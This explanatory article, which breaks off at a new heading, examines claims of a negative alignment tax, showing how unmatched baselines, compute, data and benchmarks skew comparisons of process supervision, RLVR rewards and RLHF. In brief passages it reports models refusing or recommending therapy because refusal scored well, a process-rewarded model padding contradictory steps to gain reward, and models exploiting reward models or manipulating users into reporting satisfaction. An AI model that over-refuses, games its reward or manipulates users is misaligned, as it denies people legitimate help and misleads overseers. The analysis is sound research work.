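# Weak baselines and unmatched compute in claims of a negative alignment tax

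## What a claim of a negative alignment tax compares

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers and users intend. A developer who uses a safer method instead of the best less safe one usually loses some performance, money or time, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", alignment destroys all performance, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

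An alignment tax is negative when the safer method performs better than the less safe one. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, treats this as a general possibility. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims it for one method, process supervision, "at least in the math domain". Process supervision is a checkable training method, meaning one that should make a model's reasoning or output easier for people or other models to verify.

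Some definitions of the alignment tax rule out a negative value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* granted that techniques invented for alignment may also improve capabilities, but objected that describing a whole technique as having a literally negative tax stretches the meaning of both words. The objection has some merit, because a technique has a tax only relative to whatever it replaces.

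### Three kinds of tax, and why the sign matters

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researcher time, computing and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that alignment cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, but repeating it later would have taken about three because OpenAI could reuse code and data.

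Negative-tax claims concern the performance tax. They report that one method scores higher than another, but the higher-scoring method can still have a large development tax. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their best model for judging mathematical solutions on 800,000 human labels, each for a single step of a solution. The alternative form of feedback needed no human labels, since a program could check the final answers. A chart of test scores doesn't show the cost of labeling. Whether that cost is worth paying depends partly on scale, because most development costs, according to Leike, do not grow with the size of the model.

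Leike also proposed expressing a performance tax as extra computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing per answer to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. He puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. That figure is right only if the four come on top of a discarded first attempt; otherwise the tax is 30%. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) uses "monitorability tax" in a similar way, for the extra computing or slight loss of capability that a developer accepts in return for reasoning that is easier to monitor.

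The sign of an alignment tax matters because developers compete. Leike argues that if several companies start from equally capable models, the one that gives up some capability for alignment will lose the customers who care about that capability. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for language models, because customers can easily switch providers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he concedes that the products differed in other ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, concludes that alignment techniques need a low tax, or future developers will have an incentive to leave capable systems unaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts complexity of implementation as part of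 the tax for the same reason. If the tax were negative, even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt the safer method because it scored higher.

This argument is weaker outside the market. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. If their work costs 1% as much as developing a new system, an alignment tax of 1,000% raises that cost to only 11%.

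### The methods, on one arithmetic problem

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a short word problem that shows how the methods differ. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save? The bundle costs 0.8 × $20 = $16, so the three services cost $26 and Tim saves $34. A language model overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8, and answered $42.

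Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so the solution that ends in 42 gets a single label, "wrong". Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so a labeller would accept the price of Netflix and mark the price of the bundle as the first mistake. The two methods differ most on solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model applies the discount to only one of the two bundled services, gets $18 for the bundle, and then adds $10 and $18 to get $26. The errors cancel and the answer is 34. Outcome supervision rewards this solution in full, while process supervision marks the bundle price wrong. The safety case for process supervision is that it rewards reasoning that a person has examined and accepted.

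Either kind of feedback often trains a separate reward model, which learns to score solutions, instead of directly training the model that writes them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. If it gave the three steps of the $42 solution 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.09.

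Best-of-N samples N solutions from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. If five attempts at Tim's problem end in 42, 34, 42, 36 and 42, the vote returns 42, but best-of-5 returns 34 if the reward model scores that solution highest. Voting is a strong baseline. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem from Google's PaLM-540B and took the majority answer. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

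A generative verifier writes out a check of a solution before judging it. On Tim's problem an ordinary reward model gave the wrong answer a score of 0.999, close to certainty that it was right. The generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues worked out the price of the bundle again, found the mistake, and gave a score of 0.0015. That score is an average over K written checks:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

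Here each p is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes, the answer is correct" after one written check, and K, the number of checks, was 32. Writing that many checks takes far more compute than outputting a single number.

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the solutions. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. A simple rule can set the reward. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gave its problem-solving model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Rules like this need well-structured reference answers, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that work using them has therefore been mostly limited to mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The reward can also come from a reward model.

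Researchers measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Training compute is the number of FLOPs used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to produce its answers. Best-of-16 uses about sixteen times the inference compute of a single solution, plus the compute used by the reward model.

### The formula and its error terms

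Write P(m, R) for the score of method m when it receives resources R. The performance tax is then

T = P(baseline, R) − P(checkable method, R)

where the baseline is the method or model against which the checkable method is compared. If the baseline solves 70% of the test problems and the checkable method 73% with the same resources, T is −3 points, a negative tax. R has to be the same in both terms, and it has to be stated, since one method may lead on a small budget and trail on a large one.

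Published definitions can be looser. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Their baseline is therefore the model before safety training, not the best model that a less safe method could have produced from it with the same further training. They also caution that the data, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity can contribute to the loss they measure.

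Now let the baseline receive different resources, R′. The measured gap G is

G = P(baseline, R′) − P(checkable method, R)

Adding and subtracting P(baseline, R) splits the gap in two:

G = T + [P(baseline, R′) − P(baseline, R)]

The bracket is the amount by which unequal resources moved the baseline's score. Changing the resources one at a time, first tuning, then compute, then data, breaks it into three error terms. The benchmark and the scale need separate treatment, because both methods normally take the same tests at the same model size. There the error is the difference between T on the chosen tests, or at the tested size, and T on the tasks and sizes that the claim is about. Altogether:

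G = T + E(tuning) + E(compute) + E(data) + E(benchmark) + E(scale)

This holds exactly by definition, where T now means the tax on the tasks and at the size in question. The individual terms can vary even though their sum does not. If extra data help only a model with enough compute to use them, the split between E(data) and E(compute) depends on whether data or compute changes first.

As an invented example, suppose the true tax is +2 points. The baseline ran on default settings (−3), produced one answer where the checkable method chose among several (−4), and had no human labels (−1). The chosen tests favored the checkable method (−1), while the small test models favored the baseline (+1). The measured gap is 2 − 3 − 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −6, so a tax of 2 points appears to be a gain of 6.

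| Term | What differs | Below zero: flatters the checkable method | Above zero: flatters the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(tuning) | Settings tried, and compute spent trying them | The baseline runs on default settings | The checkable method is new and its good settings are unknown |
| E(compute) | FLOPs in training or in producing answers | The checkable method samples or writes more | Only the baseline may reason at length before answering |
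| E(data) | Training examples and labels | Only the checkable method gets human labels | The baseline trains on many more solutions |
| E(benchmark) | Tests chosen, against the tasks that matter | The tests have steps that are easy to judge | The tests leave out tasks on which checking helps |
| E(scale) | Model size and length of training | The gain fades in larger models | The loss fades in larger models |

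### Working out the direction of an error

A flawed comparison can also make the checkable method look worse. Kim and Lee trained a model in a prover-verifier game, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, while a second role tries to pass off wrong answers as right. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the test problems, against 57.0% for a model trained only to be correct, a measured tax of 34.7 points. But the correctness-only model reasoned step by step before it answered, and the game-trained model did not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this difference may be the main cause of the loss. If they are right, the true tax is smaller than the measured one.

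The comparison for their own remedy errs in the opposite direction. They kept the correctness-only model as a solver and trained a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. Accuracy was 56.9%, a tax of only 0.1 points against the 57.0% baseline, but each answer now requires output from two models. A baseline given that much inference compute might have scored higher.

The choice of model size can also make the safer method look worse than it is. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave language models of up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt of example conversations. The prompt reduced the capabilities of the small models but left those of the large ones roughly unchanged, so a test on small models alone would have overstated the tax. Faulty scoring, which is separate from the five terms, can also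 cause errors. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied one 4-billion-parameter model, using scoring that allowed for measurement artefacts and equivalence tests fixed in advance. Together, these prevented a false conclusion that the model's performance had collapsed.

A comparison can be uneven in both directions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) used an ORM and a PRM to choose among 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem, all written by the same model. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The PRM started from the finished ORM and was then trained on human step labels, so it had more training, which favours it. But the step labels covered only 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, while the ORM was trained on 96 solutions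 to each of about 7,000 problems, so process supervision had little data with which to show an advantage. The PRM's extra training could have produced the 0.7-point gain, and the small number of step labels could have hidden a larger one. The two error rates alone can't show which effect was stronger.

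## Process supervision in mathematics, the best-known claim

The comparison of an ORM with a PRM on GSM8K was part of a larger experiment at DeepMind. Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision both for training the model that writes solutions and for choosing among its solutions. Every method started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Process and outcome supervision led to correct final answers almost equally often. Half a year later, a team at OpenAI reported a clear lead for process supervision and called it a negative alignment tax.

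### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace errors matter more for safety because a program can check an answer against a known solution but can't easily detect bad reasoning that leads to the right number.

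The outcome-supervised model began with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer. The process-supervised model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written for about 7,100 GSM8K problems, so its process supervision came from example steps rather than grades on its own steps. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose the answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by an ORM's scores.

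| Choice among 96 solutions | Supervision of the model | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Majority voting | Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Weighted by an ORM | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Weighted by an ORM | Process | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Process supervision is ahead on final answers by 1.2 points with the plain vote and 1.8 with the weighted one, so the measured performance tax is slightly negative in both cases. But with 1,319 test problems, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.6 and 1.4 points, if the two scores are treated as independent. Uesato and colleagues reasonably call the results similar. The trace error rates differ by about eight points with either vote. They are noisier, because raters checked only 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is an average. It would be 7.9% counting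 only the solutions that both raters faulted, and 31.7% counting those that either did.

The final-answer scores also come from an unequal comparison. The process-supervised model learned from hundreds of tokens (word pieces) of human writing per problem, while the outcome-supervised model learned from an answer of one to four tokens, which favors process supervision. The selection method slightly favors the outcome-supervised model, because the researchers picked the best of the five rounds by its error on the test problems but used separate validation problems to decide when to stop training the imitator.

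Training on final answers alone can leave errors in a model's reasoning uncorrected. In one published example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The outcome-supervised model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues chose this example because the error was especially bad.

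Most surprisingly, the ORM's judgments agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. When they trained the few-shot model to produce solutions that the ORM scored highly, instead of rewarding right answers directly, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, so outcome labels delivered much of the benefit of process supervision. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

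### The large experiment: 800,000 human labels

Lightman and colleagues built their large models from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy, the generator, wrote all the solutions, with each step on its own line. Human labelers marked steps positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers deliberately trained the PRM only on labels up to that point. With this restriction, step labels carry the same information as a final-answer label when a solution is right throughout, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong.

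The 800,000 labels, which OpenAI released as PRM800K, cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a much harder benchmark than GSM8K. The researchers moved 4,500 of the benchmark's test problems into training and kept the remaining 500 for testing. They used active learning to choose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, they took solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have missed a mistake in each, and then retrained the PRM on the new labels. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended in a right answer.

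The ORM's training set consisted of 100 unselected solutions per problem from the generator, and a program checked their final answers. The set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and had no solutions in common with it. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions alone would have handicapped it, because so few of them were correct. The team tried mixing those solutions with random ones, but the ORM did not improve.

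For the test, the generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems, and each reward model picked one. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The measured tax is 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 points, a difference of 29 problems. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with that number.

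How much of this could be luck in the choice of test problems? For a score p on n problems, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.782 × 0.218/500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points for the PRM. The same formula gives 2.0 points for the ORM. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(1.8² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7 points, and the lead would be only a little over twice that. But both reward models chose from the same solutions to the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose, as an invented example, that the PRM alone solved 39 problems and the ORM alone solved 10, which gives the observed difference of 29. The standard error of the difference is then

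√(39 + 10 − 29²/500)/500 ≈ 0.014

and the lead is about four standard errors. Luck in the test problems is therefore an unlikely explanation. Neither calculation covers the variation that would come from training the reward models again. The spread that Lightman and colleagues plotted for this experiment comes only from redrawing the solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" is more cautious about the comparison than the phrase "negative alignment tax" suggests. It says the two training sets "are not directly comparable". The researchers trained the best reward model they could with each kind of supervision, and designed a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the labels.

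### The small experiment: identical solutions

This experiment used models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and every reward model in a comparison learned from the same solutions. Human labels for all of them would have cost too much, so the large PRM labeled them instead.

For process supervision, the large PRM labeled the steps of each solution up to the first one it classified as wrong. It classified a step as wrong if it assigned a probability above 20% to the negative label. Outcome supervision came in two versions. In one, the large PRM passed a solution only if it classified every step as correct, and the small ORM learned only whether the solution had passed. In the other, a program checked the final answer.

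Lightman and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and tested it by best-of-500. Process supervision did best at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer labels, because a final-answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues prefer the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels as the baseline because, they say, lucky solutions are unusually common in MATH, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. It is the stronger of the two ORMs, which is a good reason to use it. But it is an odd example of a less safe method, since a model that had learned from human step labels checked every step before passing a solution. A developer who wanted to avoid step labels could not have built it. It does isolate the value of knowing where the mistake is,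 because its labels come from the same source as the PRM's and leave out only the location. The final-answer ORM is closer to what a developer would use in practice. Process supervision beat both ORMs, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of its advantage.

The small experiment has weaknesses too. According to the paper's appendices, all the PRMs trained for two passes over their data and the ORMs for one. The second pass helped when the dataset was small, and if that also applied to the small models, part of the PRM's lead on the smallest training sets came from extra training. Extra training is a weaker explanation for the lead at 200 solutions per problem, because a second pass helps less on larger datasets. The simulated labels may also have been more consistent than human ones, since labelers could join the main phase of the project if they agreed with the researchers' labels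 at least 75% of the time. The same number of human labels might therefore have produced a smaller lead.

### Fresh exam questions

Problems from MATH appear on many websites, and some were probably in GPT-4's pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues expected this to inflate all the scores about equally. As a check, they tested the large reward models on exams published after that data was collected: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

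| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM leads the ORM by 9.1 points overall, more than on MATH. But the ORM was a poor baseline on all three AP exams, where a majority vote with no reward model did better. The ORM beat voting overall only because of its large advantage on the AMC problems. Taking the better of the two on each exam gives a combined baseline of about 67.2% and reduces the PRM's lead to 5.7 points, almost exactly its lead on MATH. This calculation favors the baseline, since nobody would have known in advance which method to use on which exam. The individual exams are too small to rank the methods reliably. On the AMC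 problems, for example, the PRM's lead over the ORM is between three and four questions.

The chemistry and physics questions extend the test slightly beyond mathematics, but they still have short answers that a program can check. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) has since compared outcome and process reward models across 14 domains.

### What was equal and what was not

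The large experiment used the same generator and the same number of candidate solutions for both reward models, and these are the factors that most affect a best-of-N score. Both reward models were also based on GPT-4, so scoring a solution should have taken about the same amount of compute with either. Most of the differences between them were in training.

| Resource in the large experiment | ORM | PRM | Probably favors |
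|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions at test time | 1,860 per problem | The same 1,860 | Neither |
| Number of training solutions | 100 per problem | 75,000 in all | ORM |
| Choice of training solutions | Random | Mostly convincing wrong ones | PRM |
| Labels | Automatic check of the answer | About 800,000 human step labels | PRM |
| Passes over the data | One | Two | PRM, slightly |
| Tuning | An earlier recipe with small changes | A sweep of settings on a tenth of the data | PRM, perhaps |

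The ORM's larger training set biases the comparison against a negative tax, so correcting for it should increase the PRM's lead. If the ORM used the same 12,000 problems, it saw 1.2 million solutions in its single pass. The PRM saw 150,000 in two passes over 75,000 solutions, an eighth as many. Selecting which solutions to label makes up for some of this difference. In the small experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that active learning made each labeled solution worth about 2.6 random ones. If that estimate carries over to the large experiment, the PRM's 75,000 solutions were worth about 195,000, still far fewer than the ORM had. But the ORM didn't improve when the team added the PRM's solutions to its training set, so it may already have had as many as it could use, in which case the extra solutions gave it very little advantage.

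The labels are the largest mismatch in the PRM's favor and the hardest to classify, because more detailed feedback is what defines process supervision. The extra detail is no error in a test of whether step labels beat final-answer labels on the same solutions. But it matters a great deal to the claim that a developer gets a better system for the same money, because the final-answer labels were nearly free. Neither experiment compared the methods at equal cost.

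The tuning difference looks minor. Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates were important for stable PRM training, which made a sweep worthwhile, and that the ORM was insensitive to most settings within a reasonable range. They also tried four rules for combining step scores into a solution score and used the best. The other three gave between 77.4% and 77.8% on the test problems, so even the worst would have left the PRM five points ahead.

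A stronger way of using the ORM might have narrowed the gap more. Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and chose the answer with the largest total. This lowered the error by about one point compared with taking the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues tried this weighted voting with the PRM and saw no noticeable improvement. It may help an ORM more, because one wrong solution with a very high score does less harm when many others also count.

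### Choosing answers and learning to write them

Lightman and colleagues state that they chose not to train the generator with either reward model. Their result is about picking a good solution from up to 1,860 candidates. A developer who generates only one answer per question can benefit only if the PRM is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Even then, the PRM's lead might not carry over, because a model in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in its reward model.

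OpenAI's announcement blurred the distinction between training the reward model and training the model that writes the reasoning. It described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and said process supervision has a safety benefit because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. In the experiments, only the reward model learned from the step labels, and the model that wrote the reasoning received no reward.

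Uesato and colleagues had already run the missing comparison on GSM8K, using little human step data. They trained one imitation model against an ORM and another against a PRM, then chose each model's final answers with the type of reward model it was trained against. Process supervision showed no advantage, with final-answer error at 12.7% for the ORM and 12.9% for the PRM, and trace error at 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

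The more recent *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) did find a negative tax. The experiment applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with the same training settings for every kind of reward. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the GSM8K reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. The model solved 63.73% of test problems with the process reward and 53.75% with the outcome reward, a measured tax of −10 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the choice of test problems doesn't explain it.

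The process reward, however, drew on worked solutions that the outcome reward did not use. The mixed rewards also raise doubts about the stability of the training. With 90% and 50% of the weight on process, the scores were 61.10% and 57.40%, in line with the overall trend. With 10%, the score dropped to 49.30%, below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting signals, but ordinary variation between training runs could also produce it.

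On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% of the outcome-rewarded model's. The process-rewarded model wrote long, often contradictory solutions, which is a way to collect credit for individual steps without arguing coherently. The mixture with 90% weight on process reached 60% and lost less than three points of accuracy. The sample is small (ten well-formed solutions against eighteen), but if the difference is real, the pure process reward is not an example of a negative alignment tax, because it raised the score but made the reasoning harder to check.

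### Why the two teams disagreed

Lightman and colleagues list three differences from the earlier work: a more capable model, harder problems and much more process supervision. They emphasize the amount of supervision most. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, while PRM800K has about 80 times as many, covering 48 times as many solutions. In the small experiment, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar scores, as on GSM8K, but process supervision scored higher when both were trained on the same number of solutions.

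Their data support this explanation over the alternatives. The small models showed the same advantage, so it does not require a model as capable as GPT-4. The PRM also led in all five difficulty bands of MATH, including the easiest, so the harder problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the amount of supervision explains only why the two reward models scored similarly on GSM8K, not why imitating about 7,100 human-written solutions gave so little advantage in final-answer accuracy over training on final answers alone.

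The teams even describe the label savings in opposite ways. Uesato and colleagues say that outcome supervision reached a similar error with less labeling, while Lightman and colleagues say of the same work that process supervision did so with less data. Both can be right, because the PRM learned from few solutions whose steps people had to check, while a program could label the ORM's roughly 680,000 solutions from one known answer per problem.

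As for why step labels help, Lightman and colleagues point to credit assignment, the task of working out which part of a solution caused the failure. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so the label "wrong" adds little. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how large this handicap has to be. They proved that outcome labels suffice to learn a reward for each step, with an error of at most a constant times

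H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of labeled solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward models and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how far the evaluated model's steps depart from those in the training data. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the training algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels.

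The theorem allows a considerable gap in practice. n must grow with the cube of H to hold the bound fixed, so a solution with twice as many steps can require eight times as many labeled examples. The proof also assumes that the outcome label equals the sum of the step rewards. If the step rewards stand for correct reasoning, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck violates that assumption.

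Later methods suggest that the ORM of 2023 was far from the best use of outcome labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only 3,200 outcome-labeled examples to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning while checking solutions. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the mistaken step in a solution, well above earlier outcome-trained methods that used much more data. This result weakens the assumption that a model needs human step labels to judge steps. It does not show that the PRM's lead of 5.8 points would disappear, because that lead was in choosing right answers, not finding mistakes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models.

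### Early objections

The claim spread quickly. The technology news site The Decoder presented process supervision as a way to avoid alignment taxes but reported a negative tax only for the mathematical tasks tested. OpenAI had said that nobody knew how broadly the results would generalize.

Readers of the forum LessWrong were more skeptical. One sarcastically claimed to be shocked that better training data, made with more human effort, had produced a better result. This criticism is fair for the large experiment, where the PRM had 800,000 human labels and the ORM had none. It is less fair for the small one, where the same model supplied the labels for process supervision and for one version of outcome supervision. But that model had learned from the 800,000 human labels, so the small experiment still depended on human effort, which counts toward the development tax rather than the performance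 tax.

Another commenter on OpenAI's announcement found some of the arguments for a negative tax compelling but raised a more serious objection, that the experiments measured only capability and the link to safety was only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not report how often the reasoning behind a right answer was wrong. Their closest result to a safety test came from the easiest fifth of the problems. As the number of samples grew, the ORM's accuracy on these problems fell slightly, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scored highly, while the PRM's accuracy held up.

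Uesato and colleagues had measured the reasoning directly. The trace error was 4.4% when an ORM chose among the imitation model's solutions and 3.5% when a PRM chose. These figures fall to 0.6% and 0.5% if both raters had to object, and rise to 8.3% and 6.5% if one objection was enough. The ranges overlap far too much to say that the PRM chose better reasoning.

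## Baselines that received no equivalent training

Lightman and colleagues trained both of the reward models they compared. Many other claims of a negative alignment tax come from testing a model, giving it safety training and testing it again. Further training of any kind often improves a model, but researchers who make this comparison attribute all of the improvement to safety.

The right baseline is a control: a model that gets the same further training with the safety component removed or replaced. Let M₀ be the starting model, S the safety-trained model and C the control. The before-and-after gap is then

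G = P(M₀) − P(S) = [P(C) − P(S)] − [P(C) − P(M₀)] = T − B

where T is the tax and B is what the control gains from the further training. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 50% at the start, 58% after training on helpful and harmless answers, and 61% after the same amount of training on helpful answers alone. The before-and-after gap is −8 points, which looks like a gain from safety. Measured against the control, the tax is +3 points, and B is 11.

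Deleting the safety examples from the control's training data can leave it with less training than the model it is meant to match. Replacing them with the same number of ordinary examples avoids this. The data added in safety training can also teach a model something unrelated to safety that lowers its scores, in which case a before-and-after comparison makes the tax look larger than it is.

### Human feedback and the "alignment bonus"

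The best-known before-and-after result comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training makes a model less capable. For large models, they answered "an almost-categorical no".

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two replies to collect comparisons for helpfulness. To collect comparisons for harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply, which the training then discouraged.

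Bai and colleagues compared RLHF-trained models with raw language models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. With no worked examples in the prompt, models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy after RLHF. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on every benchmark except a trivia quiz. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses".

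A raw language model has only learned to continue text. Even a developer with no interest in harmlessness would have used RLHF to make it as helpful as possible before deploying it. The alignment bonus measured against a raw model therefore includes everything the trained model gained from learning to answer questions at all.

Two of the paper's results suggest that this part was large. First, when the prompt contained worked examples, the big RLHF models only matched the raw ones. Worked examples show a raw model what kind of answer to give, so much of the bonus probably came from learning what the task was. Second, RLHF improved the scores of large code models on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, although the feedback contained almost no code. The improvement remained after the researchers picked the best of ten sampling settings for each 52-billion-parameter model. But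 the code model without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF model when its prompt described a helpful, honest assistant and included a couple of coding examples. That comparison is uneven too, since the RLHF model had no such examples in its prompt, but it shows that a similar gain was available without human feedback.

Bai and colleagues trained a control model on the helpfulness data alone, but they compared it with the helpful-and-harmless model only through human judgments, not on the benchmarks. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only model, so harmlessness had a positive tax on this measure. When each model was compared with professional writers, however, crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's replies 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect that the writers' prompts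 differed from the conversations crowdworkers usually had.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes part of the alignment tax to how its training data was collected. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but rarely saw a good answer to a harmful request, and refusing was an easy way to score well. Earlier in the project, many models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Better data might have reduced this tax without making the model less safe.

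The experiments on reward models came closer to a matched comparison. Each reward model was trained on about 42,000 comparisons, and the share about harmlessness ranged from none to all. Models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did worse than chance on the other. In a related test, raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. So the two aims conflict, though less in large models. These figures measure how well a reward model predicts human choices, not how capable an assistant is.

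Bai and colleagues did run the kind of control that the alignment bonus lacked, but for a different claim, that collecting fresh feedback every week improves a model. Their weekly-updated model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so they trained two new models on equal amounts of data with identical settings. Crowdworkers still preferred the one trained partly on fresh feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, makes the corresponding comparison for harmlessness. It reports that a model trained by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone. Benchmark scores for such a pair, trained on equal amounts of data, would show whether harmlessness training itself produces a bonus.

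### The 2024 debate

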